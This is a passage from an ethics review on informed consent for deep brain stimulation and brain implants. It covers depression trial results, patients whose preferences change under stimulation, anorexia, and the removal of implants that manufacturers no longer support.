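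Both groups improved, but the active group did hardly any better. Twelve of its 60 patients responded (20%), compared with five of the 30 in the sham group (17%). A standard approximation puts the true difference between 13 percentage points in favour of sham and 20 points in favour of stimulation. DBS may therefore still help, but BROADEN made it unlikely that the effect is as large as the trial's designers had hoped.

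The trial stopped recruiting well short of its planned 201 patients. The FDA had required a futility analysis, a check on whether the trial still had a reasonable chance of success, once at least 75 patients had reached six months. The investigators simulated the remaining patients' results 5,000 times, using response rates halfway between those they had hoped for and those they had seen. The trial had to end if fewer than 10% of the simulations produced a significant benefit, and the sponsor could also choose to stop it at a higher figure.

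Results looked better after the controlled phase. MDedge (2017) reported that 48% of patients in the stimulation group had responded at two years, more than doctors would expect from ordinary care. The stimulation may need longer than six months to work. But by two years, all the patients knew their devices were on, and they could change their drugs and psychotherapy. Some would probably have improved anyway, and there was no longer a sham group to show how many.

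The same pattern appeared with a different brain target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. According to *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression*, 53% of patients in open-label studies had responded after a year and 71% at the last follow-up, but a randomised trial at several hospitals failed to meet its main goal.

This makes it difficult to say when a patient is too optimistic. Her belief that she has an even chance of feeling much better in two years is consistent with the open-label results, but no one has shown that the device itself gives her an even chance of getting better. Researchers should give her the results from both phases of BROADEN and explain why they differ.

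### Trials since BROADEN

Abbott (2024) launched TRANSCEND as a pivotal trial, the kind that companies use to seek approval for a device. It is due to include 100 people for whom at least four antidepressant treatments have failed. Half will receive sham stimulation for 12 months, twice as long as in BROADEN, after which everyone can have the active treatment. The longer comparison should help show whether BROADEN ended its controlled phase too soon. It also means that half the participants will wait a year after brain surgery for stimulation to begin. The trial was still recruiting in June 2026 and is expected to finish in April 2029.

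Most of the encouraging evidence still comes from open-label studies. *Long-Term Outcomes of Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* followed 28 patients for four to eight years, with response rates of at least 50% and remission rates of at least 30%. In a trial by researchers in the UK and China, 13 of 26 patients improved and nine of them reached near-complete remission, according to Neuroscience News.

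In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University announced that all six patients in its trial had responded to a system that adjusts stimulation to each patient's brain activity, and that five were in remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group. The team leader's company plans trials for regulatory approval in 2027. The results are promising, but so were those of the 2005 pilot, which also had six patients.

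Even patients who aren't desperate can get unrealistic expectations from reports of such studies. In its article on the launch of TRANSCEND, Implantable Device reported that in earlier open-label studies, symptoms had improved by at least half in three out of four people over two to eight years. Readers would need to know about BROADEN to understand why this doesn't mean a new patient has a 75% chance of benefiting from the device.

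The hope of eventually finding a better setting also needs testing against results. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* reports on 25 patients who had a year of adjustments followed by a year of maintenance. Eight were responders at the end, or 32% of those who had surgery. Patients who had not responded after the first year did not improve in the second. Several of Thomson and colleagues' patients, who were only about three months into their individual adjustments, called their treatment a "work in progress". That was reasonable at that stage, but a patient who said it after two years would have much less evidence for it.

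### Capacity when a patient doesn't care about dying

Fisher and colleagues' results are good evidence that severe depression doesn't by itself remove the capacity to consent. They cannot show that every severely depressed person has that capacity, because trials screen out many people who might lack it. BROADEN, for example, excluded people with psychotic disorders and required a score above 24 out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, report that studies have linked incapacity more closely to mania, psychosis and problems with planning and reasoning than to any particular diagnosis.

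Depression can also make people too pessimistic about a treatment. The inpatients in Lawrence and colleagues' study felt that their illness interfered with weighing risks and benefits, even though most were inclined to refuse. If doctors question a depressed patient's capacity only when she agrees to surgery, they may miss a refusal that rests on a mistaken belief that nothing could help her.

A severely depressed patient may understand a risk and still not care about it, because not caring is part of the illness. Capacity interviews are less suited to this problem. Patient 4 recalled thinking "I want to die anyway" when told that the operation could be fatal. Thomson and colleagues think that hopelessness will inevitably affect how such patients judge risk, and that researchers should acknowledge this and work harder on consent.

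Indifference to death shouldn't automatically invalidate consent. A patient may find life with depression unbearable and still want to recover, and the operation serves that aim. It would be different if she wanted surgery mainly because it might kill her. Doctors can ask how she would feel about surviving with a stroke and the same depression, or with a device that did nothing. If she worries about those outcomes, she is still weighing the decision, but if she doesn't care about them either, there is a much stronger reason to wait.

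### Should trials exclude desperate people?

One argument for exclusion is that valid consent requires the ability to refuse, and people who cannot bear their lives cannot refuse the only treatment left. The same reasoning would invalidate a dying cancer patient's consent to surgery. It also overstates the effect of desperation. Lawrence and colleagues' inpatients were willing to turn DBS down. One of the Australian patients went ahead, but she evidently thought she had a decision to make. She described feeling alone with it because most people would not advise her either way.

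Excluding desperate patients would also be hard to reconcile with sensible rules about risk. Researchers restrict DBS to people whom other treatments have failed because nobody should have experimental brain surgery when a safer treatment might work. This restriction selects for desperate people. Researchers who excluded them would have to operate on patients with better alternatives or not run the trial.

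Excluding desperate patients from a trial removes an option they may reasonably prefer and gives them nothing in its place. This argument is more defensible than the claim, sometimes made by supporters of inclusion, that exclusion takes away a desperate patient's best option. After BROADEN, the evidence does not support that stronger claim. Joining a trial can mean going months without stimulation or a change of medication, and BROADEN did not accept people who were likely to need ECT during the study. For some patients, continuing ordinary treatment may be better.

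Patients who say they have nothing to lose are sometimes factually wrong, however. In BROADEN, 28 patients had 40 serious adverse events, and the investigators attributed eight of these, in seven patients, to the device or the surgery. Of Thomson and colleagues' six patients, two improved meaningfully, three had little or no benefit and one became more depressed. Having an implant can also rule out later options. BROADEN excluded people with previous surgery inside the skull, so a patient who joins one trial may be unable to join a better one. Anyone who says they have nothing to lose should hear about these possibilities before agreeing.

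### Can better consent procedures help?

Patients in the Australian trial had unusually thorough preparation. One caregiver counted at least 40 discussions with the team. Patients also had to appear before the Victorian Mental Health Tribunal, where three members checked their capacity to consent and whether the operation was suitable. Most found this stressful, and Thomson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it stigmatises psychiatric patients, since people with Parkinson's disease can also have cognitive problems but don't need a hearing. But the hearing gave patients a reason to learn about the operation, and one who had trouble retaining information said she had really had to work at it.

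Discussions with the team corrected some expectations. A patient and caregiver who had become very hopeful after seeing a success story in the media grew more realistic. Even after this preparation, patients were surprised by the side effects of stimulation and how long the process took. Longer explanations may not help much if they mostly cover the operation.

In *Ethical commitments, principles, and practices guiding intracranial neuroscientific research in humans*, Feinsinger, Pouratian and colleagues discuss research that isn't meant to treat the participants. They describe consent methods that other brain researchers use. Some hold several meetings over a few weeks, or have someone other than the patient's doctor take consent for the research. They also discuss "teach-back", in which the patient explains the study in their own words, but say its effectiveness needs more study.

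Some evidence from other illnesses suggests that help with decisions can work. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* describes research by Carpenter and colleagues, which found that impaired capacity could be improved in severely ill psychotic patients. But Fisher and colleagues' participants still had therapeutic misconception despite excellent capacity scores, so improving capacity may not remove it. None of the interview studies of DBS for depression compared consent procedures. TRANSCEND would be a good place to do so, for example by randomly assigning some candidates to explain the sham period and the BROADEN results back to an independent interviewer.

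Thomson and colleagues recommend repeating the consent process during a trial. This would help patients decide whether to continue with stimulation, but it comes too late for the decision about surgery. Patient 4 thought that researchers shouldn't warn people how long and difficult the search for a stimulation setting can be, because the warning would have been very upsetting. Patient 4 would have gone ahead anyway, but the same warning might lead another patient to decline.

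## When the treatment changes the person who must consent

DBS for depression is meant to change how a patient feels, but it may also change what the patient wants, and so whether they choose to continue it. This problem arose for a man with Parkinson's disease when stimulation made him manic. It could also arise for people with anorexia nervosa if stimulation changes how they feel about food, their bodies and the treatment.

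### Manic or bedridden

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation was now making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) explains that, as his disease progressed, the range of settings that gave him both reasonable movement and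 sound judgement narrowed until none remained.

The patient could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was not making him manic, because he had capacity only then. He chose the psychiatric ward, so the regional psychiatric hospital admitted him as a legally committed patient.

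His doctors were right to ask him with the device off, but some patients should be asked with it on. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) imagine Margaret, who has epilepsy. Without stimulation, her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so doctors should ask her with the device on. If a patient with a stimulator lacks capacity, they recommend switching the device to its other state at least once and trying again.

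People can validly consent to losing the capacity to consent, as patients do whenever they agree to a general anaesthetic. But an anaesthetic wears off within hours, whereas this man might have stayed manic for the rest of his life. Doctors can reduce that difference by turning the stimulation down from time to time and asking whether he still prefers the ward. He would be unable to move for a few hours, but that seems worth it for the chance to change his mind.

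The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer interprets such cases differently. According to *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to her work, she thinks respecting a patient's competence can conflict with respecting their authenticity, roughly the self they recognise as their own. On her reading, the Dutch patient may have felt more authentic when stimulated. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative and notes that it rests on one patient. The man may simply have hated being bedridden. His consent would have been valid with either motive, since he had capacity and had experienced both conditions.

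### Three ways stimulation might treat anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa starve themselves, sometimes to death. *The Real Moral Obligation Is to Pursue Every Possible Avenue* (Zrinzo, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes its severe, long-lasting form as the mental disorder with the highest mortality. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for anorexia is experimental, and researchers have suggested several targets. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) argues that the choice of target matters ethically, because stimulation might act on desire, control or emotion.

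Stimulating the brain's reward system might make food more appealing or increase the motivation to eat. These effects are separate, since people can want something without enjoying it. Maslen and colleagues think the value of a new desire depends on whether the patient believes she has good reason to act on it. Some patients have decided to recover but cannot bring themselves to eat. A stronger desire for food would help them do what they already think best. Other patients still believe they should be thin, and stimulation would give them an appetite that conflicts with that belief. Some researchers fear that a patient who gains weight while her body image stays distorted could end up in a "psychological hell", though nobody had reported such a case when Maslen and colleagues wrote.

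Stimulation might instead give patients more control over compulsive dieting. It could weaken the compulsion, which would help someone whose dieting no longer serves any goal of hers. Or it could strengthen her ability to resist the compulsion, and she would decide whether to use it. Maslen and colleagues think this second effect would promote her autonomy without undermining it. However, it may also be the least reliable way to make her eat, so it might not save her life. They cite a hypothesis that patients already use mental control to suppress a growing desire for food. If so, a patient who still wants to be thin might use better control to starve herself more effectively.

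The third possibility is to reduce anxiety and low mood. In a pilot study by Lipsman and colleagues, six patients received stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate, the same region that BROADEN targeted for depression. After nine months, three of them weighed more for their height than they had historically. The researchers suspected that better mood had helped the patients benefit from ordinary treatment, though six people are too few to establish this. Anxiety can also distort beliefs. A patient who panics at the sight of her body may take the panic as proof that she is fat, and calming her could help her see the evidence clearly. But when an interviewer asked one patient to imagine a magic wand that removed her anorexia, she said she couldn't accept it because "it was my identity". Doctors should discuss this possible loss of identity before surgery, even if they think the patient would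 be better off.

### Brain surgery to avoid force-feeding

Doctors sometimes force-feed patients with severe anorexia to keep them alive. Maslen and colleagues think there are good reasons never to force deep brain stimulation on anyone. But a patient who expects doctors to force-feed her if she refuses the surgery may agree to it mainly to avoid that. Maslen and colleagues compare this with Feinberg's account of coercion, in which a threat makes the consequences of refusing too bad to accept.

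She may also misjudge what she is agreeing to. She may know that she could not fight off a feeding tube but believe that she could resist new urges to eat. Surgery would then look like a way to avoid both eating and being force-fed. If the stimulation produced urges she could not resist, she would have consented without understanding its main effect.

Interviews suggest that this kind of pressure is common in existing treatment. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women in England who had anorexia or had recently had it. Only two had ever been under a formal order for compulsory treatment, but 15 described losing their freedom of choice. One recalled staff saying that if she refused to gain weight, she would go to hospital and be "on tubes and drips". She agreed to gain weight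 as an outpatient.

Maslen and colleagues suggest that an independent panel review the treatment and make clear to the patient that nobody is forcing her to accept it. More radically, they suggest that doctors promise not to force-feed her, even to save her life. DBS might then, paradoxically, be most ethical where force-feeding is impossible.

The promise would remove the pressure, but it could cost the patient her life. All 29 participants in Tan and colleagues' study thought compulsory treatment was justified when someone would otherwise die. It would be better to keep the decisions about surgery and force-feeding separate. Doctors could tell the patient that refusing surgery will not bring force-feeding any sooner, and that accepting surgery will not rule out force-feeding if she later becomes dangerously ill. She might still hope to avoid the tube by getting better, but that is a reason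 to want any effective treatment. Doctors would have to mean what they said, so a separate team should decide about feeding.

It also matters whether the patient's fear of being force-fed is accurate. On Wertheimer's test, doctors coerce her if they threaten to force-feed her when she has a right to refuse. If she has only imagined the threat, the problem with her consent is a misunderstanding, which an honest explanation may correct.

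### Can anyone make an informed choice to be changed?

Unlike the Dutch patient, someone considering a first implant does not know what both options are like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that not knowing this can make an informed choice impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and changes them personally, for example by altering their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent.

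Her argument is easiest to see in terms of expected value. A standard theory of rational choice tells people to compare their options by calculating, for each one:

EV = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The probability of an outcome is p(o), and its value to the person choosing is u(o). Before a transformative experience, people cannot know what some outcomes would be like for them, so they cannot assign those outcomes a u(o). They also don't know whether to judge outcomes by their present preferences or the ones the experience will give them. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* distinguishes this from ordinary medical uncertainty, in which a patient may not know whether she will get a side effect but can usually form a rough idea of how much it would matter to her.

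Several philosophers reply that people know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy argue that similar experiences, such as looking after a much younger sibling, can teach someone a good deal about parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin points to facts we can know in advance, such as lost sleep and money. Amy Kind thinks people with good imaginations can use familiar experiences to imagine unfamiliar ones. Paul answers Harman that if someone's earlier experience was that similar, parenthood would not be transformative for her.

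Patients can also ask people who have already had the treatment, but Sarah Moss explains why this may not be enough. If half of all patients welcome a change, a new patient can conclude that her own chance of welcoming it is 50% only if she can rule out belonging to a group with different odds. That is especially hard with DBS for anorexia, because a patient who still values thinness may react very differently from one who has decided to recover, and few patients of either kind have had the treatment.

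Paul is probably right that some patients cannot know what life after treatment will be like, but that doesn't mean they cannot consent. They need to understand the risks and uncertainties, including the possibility that their values will change. If they also had to know how the result would feel, nobody born deaf could consent to a cochlear implant. People whose alternatives are severe also know how bad their present condition is, which gives them a reason to choose treatment even if they can't imagine the result.

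Pugh argues that DBS reduces Paul's problem because patients can experience the change without committing to it permanently. This helps a patient decide whether to continue stimulation, but not whether to start, because she has to undergo brain surgery before she can try it.

### Whose preference counts?

Maslen and colleagues imagine a patient with anorexia who validly consents to deep brain stimulation. While the stimulation is on, she welcomes her new desires and asks to continue. When it is off and its effects have faded, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. We assume that she has capacity both times.

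Meier and D'Sa describe a similar conflict over a different treatment. Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she chooses a simpler operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face surgery to remove the cancer. Meier and D'Sa offer doctors five ways to proceed:

- Follow the preference she has in her usual device state.
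- Follow her latest decision.
- Follow her earliest decision.
- Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
- Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states.

Following the decision a patient makes in her usual state makes some sense for Ruth, since she will probably live with the consequences in that state. This rule cannot settle the anorexia case, because the patient is deciding which state will be her usual one. Following her latest decision would make the outcome depend on when doctors happen to ask, and following her earliest, the consent she gave before surgery, would mean relying on the choice she made when she knew least about the stimulation.

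Showing her the reasons she gave in the other state is more promising. It might reveal that she was horrified by one effect, such as the speed of her weight gain, which doctors could reduce. But Meier and D'Sa point out that she cannot judge from a neutral position, because the device is always either on or off. They also warn that these checks suit psychiatric patients less well, since switching off the stimulation may cause them extreme distress or put them in danger. Doctors may recommend a check but cannot insist on one if the patient has capacity.

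Maslen and colleagues reject the search for a true self and recommend looking at how stable the patient's preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation. The philosopher Jillian Craigie objects that dismissing the patient's horror as a symptom of anorexia is circular. Psychiatrists treat an extreme desire for thinness as part of the illness when they diagnose it, so the diagnosis alone cannot show that the desire isn't really the patient's own.

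Looking at her choices over time is the best of these approaches when they are mostly consistent, such as one panicked refusal among months of approval with the device both on and off. It gives no answer if she always says yes with the device on and no with it off. In that case, doctors should not restart the stimulation while she competently refuses it, because they would be using the device to obtain the consent they need to use it. If they think her illness has removed her capacity to decide, they should say so and justify treating her without consent, rather than rely on what she says under stimulation.

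She might try to settle the matter beforehand with an advance directive, an instruction that people give while they have capacity, usually for a time when they may have lost it. Suppose she writes before surgery, "If I ask you to stop, ignore me." Meier and D'Sa report that in English law, an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who has capacity. The law seems right in this case, because she now knows what stimulation is like, which she didn't when she signed the directive. A more modest directive could still help, such as one asking doctors to switch the device off whenever she wants but to leave the electrodes in place for some weeks in case she reconsiders.

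A directive has more authority when the patient later lacks capacity, as the Dutch man did when he was manic. Even then, doctors who can restore a patient's capacity by adjusting a device should do so and ask again before relying on the directive.

### When the treatment produces the approval

Doctors may be tempted to justify a doubtful consent by pointing out that the patient is glad afterwards. How much her gladness proves depends on whether she would have been glad anyway. In terms of probability, her approval should multiply the odds that the treatment benefited her by this ratio:

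P(approval if it benefited her) ÷ P(approval if it did not)

Suppose that 90% of patients who benefit from a treatment approve of it, compared with 30% of those who do not. A patient's approval then triples the odds that the treatment benefited them. But if stimulation lifts mood so much that 90% of both groups approve, approval leaves those odds unchanged and so is not evidence of benefit.

*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients with Parkinson's disease who moved much better after surgery and reported no side effects. Their families, however, reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania, which stopped when doctors adjusted the stimulation. Relatives can therefore provide important evidence that patients do not report, although they have preferences of their own. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and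 value* (2017) warns that patients can feel alienated if others try to impose values on them.

Many of Tan and colleagues' participants were grateful for treatment they had once resisted. Their gratitude is better evidence than approval under stimulation, because feeding someone does not directly stimulate the circuits that make things seem good. It is still limited evidence, because recovery from starvation changes how people think. The researchers also found their participants through treatment centres, so they probably missed many people who had given up on treatment, and they could not include anyone who had died.

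In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024) argue that, for some decisions, there is no definite answer to whether the law makes people better off "as judged by themselves". A patient may judge before treatment that it would make her worse off and afterwards that it made her better off, and the test has no rule for which judgement to use.

If a treatment may be causing a patient to approve of it, her approval counts for more when it persists without the treatment. If the anorexia patient still wants stimulation after several days without it, doctors have good reason to believe her. The Dutch patient's choice passed this test because he asked for stimulation when it was not affecting his judgement.

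### How often does stimulation change personality?

These cases may be unusual. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have questioned whether the evidence supports the common claim that DBS causes personality changes. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) take this challenge seriously in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* and consider how to match ethical claims to the evidence. Judging by their subtitle, "Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble", they seem to think the worry is exaggerated but not baseless.

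Much of the literature describes individual patients who changed dramatically. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert warn that such reports are especially prone to publication bias. Their warning is about studies of whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) works, but the same bias could make personality changes look more common than they are. *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* traces reports of mental effects back to 1995. It finds that results on psychiatric effects are ambiguous and that large studies from experienced hospitals tend to report less severe effects.

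Studies can also miss changes. A survey of patients alone would not have counted the two hypomanic patients, because they had no complaints. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that when a treatment radically changes people, even a randomised experiment may not identify what caused the outcome. For instance, a patient might give her personality a different score after surgery because she now understands the question differently.

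The available evidence does not support a reliable overall figure for these changes, and a single figure would combine very different ones anyway. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert distinguish literally becoming someone else, which deep brain stimulation does not cause, from a change in someone's values, habits and life story, which divorce and bereavement can also cause. They think it matters more whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. But a manic patient may find mania liberating, so researchers should also ask relatives and, where it is safe, ask the patient while the device is off.

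### When doctors cannot switch it off

Surgeons have also treated anorexia by destroying small areas of brain tissue. Pugh and three co-authors argued in 2018 that research on deep brain stimulation (DBS) should take priority over research on these lesions. Zrinzo and colleagues replied that the real obligation is to pursue every possible avenue of ethical research.

As Pugh acknowledges, lesions cost less and leave the patient with no device to maintain. A patient who knows that she panics about gaining weight might also prefer a treatment she could not switch off in a bad week.

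A lesion makes it impossible to compare what a patient wants with and without the treatment. If she says afterwards that she is glad, doctors cannot find out whether she would say so in her earlier state of mind, and if she is horrified, they cannot restore that state. The comparison is imperfect even with deep brain stimulation, which can be switched off. Pugh cites evidence from movement disorders that the brain may reorganise itself after more than four and a half years of stimulation, so switching the device off may gradually stop returning the patient to her earlier state. She also remembers what happened while it was on. Doctors should therefore make the comparison early and record the results.

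Stimulation might help someone decide about a lesion. Meier and D'Sa report a hypothesis that the current inhibits nearby neurons much as a lesion would, but only while it flows. If that is true of a particular target, a patient could try the effect for some months and say, with the device off, whether she wanted it permanently. Researchers would first have to show that stimulation at that target predicts what a lesion there does.

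## Implants that were removed or abandoned

Removing Rita Leggett's brain implant did not return her to the state she was in before she received it. The implant only recorded from her brain and never stimulated it, and surgeons removed it after about three years. Six years later, she wept when a journalist asked her about it. Her case matters for patients who might change their minds, because an implant can seem safer to them than a lesion, which surgeons cannot undo.

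### Rita Leggett's warning light

Christine Kenneally's 2021 New Yorker article, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, tells the story of Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy who had a seizure about once a week from the age of 18. She couldn't drive or swim, and none of the drugs she tried worked. One fall broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. When her neurologist offered her a place in a trial conducted by NeuroVista, a Seattle company, she agreed without hesitation.

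In November 2010, when Leggett was 49, a surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and wired it to a transmitter in her chest. Computers searched the recordings for patterns that came before her seizures. After perhaps half a dozen seizures, the researchers could tune an algorithm to her brain. A handheld unit then showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure was due. She took medication whenever she saw the light, and says she had no seizures as a result.

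The system worked this well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who had received it. Four felt more confident or more in control, one ignored the warnings, and one felt she had lost control and became depressed. Hannah Galvin gave Kenneally an account much like the last of these. Her unit flashed constantly because she was having as many as 100 tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She was enormously relieved when surgeons took the implant out, so for her the option of removal was a real protection.

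Leggett, who is Patient 6 in the interviews, said of the device that "it became me". NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. The company would not be able to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Tubig and Gilbert (2023), in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, report that Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device. They were refused, partly because nobody else could adjust its settings or replace its batteries. The trial team let her keep it for as long as possible. She said that losing it "was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete". She received no counselling after the trial.

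### What "reversible" means

Doctors often call deep brain stimulation (DBS) reversible, but Pugh shows that the word can cover several claims. Doctors can stop the current and remove the electrodes, but neither step guarantees that the brain will return to its earlier state.

When deep brain stimulation (DBS) stops, symptoms can rebound, sometimes to a worse level than before the implant, according to studies cited in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026). The paper quotes a trial participant with depression who said, "If this turns off, I get sick again." Another DBS user, whose talk Neurotech Reports covered, went into remission after a year and worries that she may one day be unable to get a new battery.

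Leggett's case is different because her device did not act on her brain. Removing it took away what it had let her do, but could not undo her experience of living with it. She had learned to make plans without fearing a seizure, and after the removal she had to live with that fear again. She may have had three good years and then returned to her original condition as far as her seizures were concerned, but she also suffered grief that she would not have felt if she had never had the implant.

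Patients other than Leggett have reacted badly to removal. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, describes a patient who was confused, disoriented and anxious after losing an implant for seizures. Some of the studies it covers report depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself. These reports do not establish how common such reactions are.

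### Does it help to know that the implant will come out?

Ian Burkhart, an American paralysed in a diving accident, received a brain implant at Ohio State University in 2014. A computer translated signals from his motor cortex into stimulation of his forearm muscles. The system let him grasp objects and move individual fingers, but only in the laboratory. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021, after seven and a half years.

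Burkhart's loss was easier to foresee than Leggett's, because he knew from the start that the study would end and had never been able to rely on the device at home. But he has said it was hard to regain movement and then lose it again.

Tubig and Gilbert interviewed a man with quadriplegia while he still had an implant that worked in much the same way. He understood that it "wasn't a forever device", but said he couldn't prepare for that. He thought losing it would have been almost as traumatic as his spinal cord injury if he had expected to keep it. Telling people in advance that an implant will be removed therefore seems to make removal less of a shock, but it doesn't let them know what the loss will be like.

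Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, distinguish whether a participant validly agreed at the outset to the implant and its eventual removal from whether that agreement still justifies removing it years later. They argue that a valid agreement can stop justifying removal if the person has come to depend on the device and experiences it as part of how she acts. In their view, not knowing beforehand what the experience would be like would not be enough to undermine the agreement in this way, because many illnesses and treatments also change people in ways they could not have imagined.

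Removing a brain implant is a new operation, so a surgeon needs a competent adult's consent at the time. This requirement doesn't depend on a theory about where the self ends. A consent form she signed years earlier can't replace her present consent, just as an advance directive can't override a competent patient's present refusal. But the right to refuse removal doesn't include a right to decades of technical support. A participant who was told that support would last two years may keep the electrodes in her head, but she isn't necessarily entitled to have engineers maintain them after that.

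Payment systems can also make removal the default. Zhao and Lin note that Hubei Province in China lists a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface. They suggest that, without a similar arrangement for keeping one, this may push hospitals towards removal.

### Second Sight's customers

Some people still have implants that the manufacturer no longer supports. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, which sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. It gave blind people crude vision made up of flashes and patches of light. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people worldwide had the company's retinal implants.

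Some people kept using the system, knowing that they might not be able to get it repaired. A Dutch user broke the external processor in 2020, got no help from Second Sight and had to find a replacement through other people. One woman's system had already shut down for good in 2013, while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and the implant stayed in her eye. Second Sight merged with a drug-delivery company in 2022.

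Leggett wanted to own her device, but Argus II users' experience shows that ownership would not have been enough. An implant of this kind needs spare parts, software and people who know how it works. Most Argus II users had received an approved product and were not research participants, so a rule about care after trials would not have protected them. More people will soon receive implants outside trials. In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for routine clinical use, according to Zhao and Lin.

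### Leaving a study with a device in your head

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings, gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Someone taking an experimental pill can use this right by not taking the next one. Someone with an implant can refuse further tests and stop sharing data, but then has to choose between three unattractive options:

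- She can have the implant removed, which means more surgery. Foulkes and colleagues note that insurers often refuse to pay for it.
- She can leave the implant switched off inside her, which carries a risk of infection and can make MRI scans difficult.
- She can go on using it, if somebody will maintain it.

Zhao and Lin say the standard interpretation of withdrawal assumes that the device is removed. Practice seems to differ, since Foulkes and colleagues report that most participants live with a deactivated implant after their trial. But Zhao and Lin are right that people need to be able to leave the research and keep the device.

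Dependence on an implant also gives the researchers power over the participant. Suppose a man speaks through an implant that only the study's engineer can repair, and the researchers ask him to accept ten more hours of testing a week. He may agree because he is afraid of losing his voice. On Wertheimer's test, the researchers coerce him if they threaten to withhold repairs they already owe him. If they owe him nothing after he leaves, the same proposal may be a harsh but legitimate offer. The right to withdraw therefore does little to protect him unless he also has a right to some support.

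Researchers should tell participants if the company's money is running out during a trial, but this information would be most useful before the operation. Someone who already has the implant can't use the news to avoid brain surgery.

### Did the removal violate Leggett's rights?

A Miami Herald headline said Leggett "was forced" to have her implant removed, but Tubig and Gilbert point out that surgeons cannot physically remove an implant without the person's consent and cooperation. If Leggett agreed to the removal, she did so because the alternative was to keep a device in her head that nobody would maintain. A severe alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. On Wertheimer's test, her consent was invalid only if somebody owed her that maintenance and was refusing to provide it.

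In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook draw on interviews over six years with one participant, who reported a greater capacity to act while she had the implant and lasting trauma after losing it. They call the case potential evidence that removing the implant infringed her rights, because it "robbed" her of capacities she had gained with the device.

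Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, consider which rights these might be, including rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. They compare the view that the implant was literally part of Leggett's mind, much as some philosophers think a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's memory, with the view that it only supported what her brain did. They conclude that sponsors and researchers have a duty to maintain such a device on either view, but that the duty is stricter if the device is part of the mind.

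The evidence for these claims comes largely from one woman's account of herself. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier study that such accounts cannot show how accurate a patient's perceptions are. They cited Leggett's feeling that she could do anything as an example of a distorted view of one's own capacities. This gives much more reason to doubt that the device turned her into a new person than to doubt that losing it hurt her, since her distress was still evident years later.

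The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz objects to special rights for the brain and mind. As Zhao and Lin summarise his view, existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already protect people against the main threats from neurotechnology. If he is right, Leggett's defenders could still argue that someone wronged her, but they should base that argument on those existing rights.

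It is harder to explain how a right against removal would have helped her. If the surgeons had left the implant in place, it would have stopped working once a part failed. She needed other people to maintain it, and NeuroVista had no money to pay them. Human rights law mainly binds governments, so any human right she had to the device would be a better argument for public funding than for a claim against a failed company. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook have shown how serious the loss can be, but even a serious loss violates a person's rights only if someone else had a duty to prevent it.

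### Who owes maintenance, and who pays?

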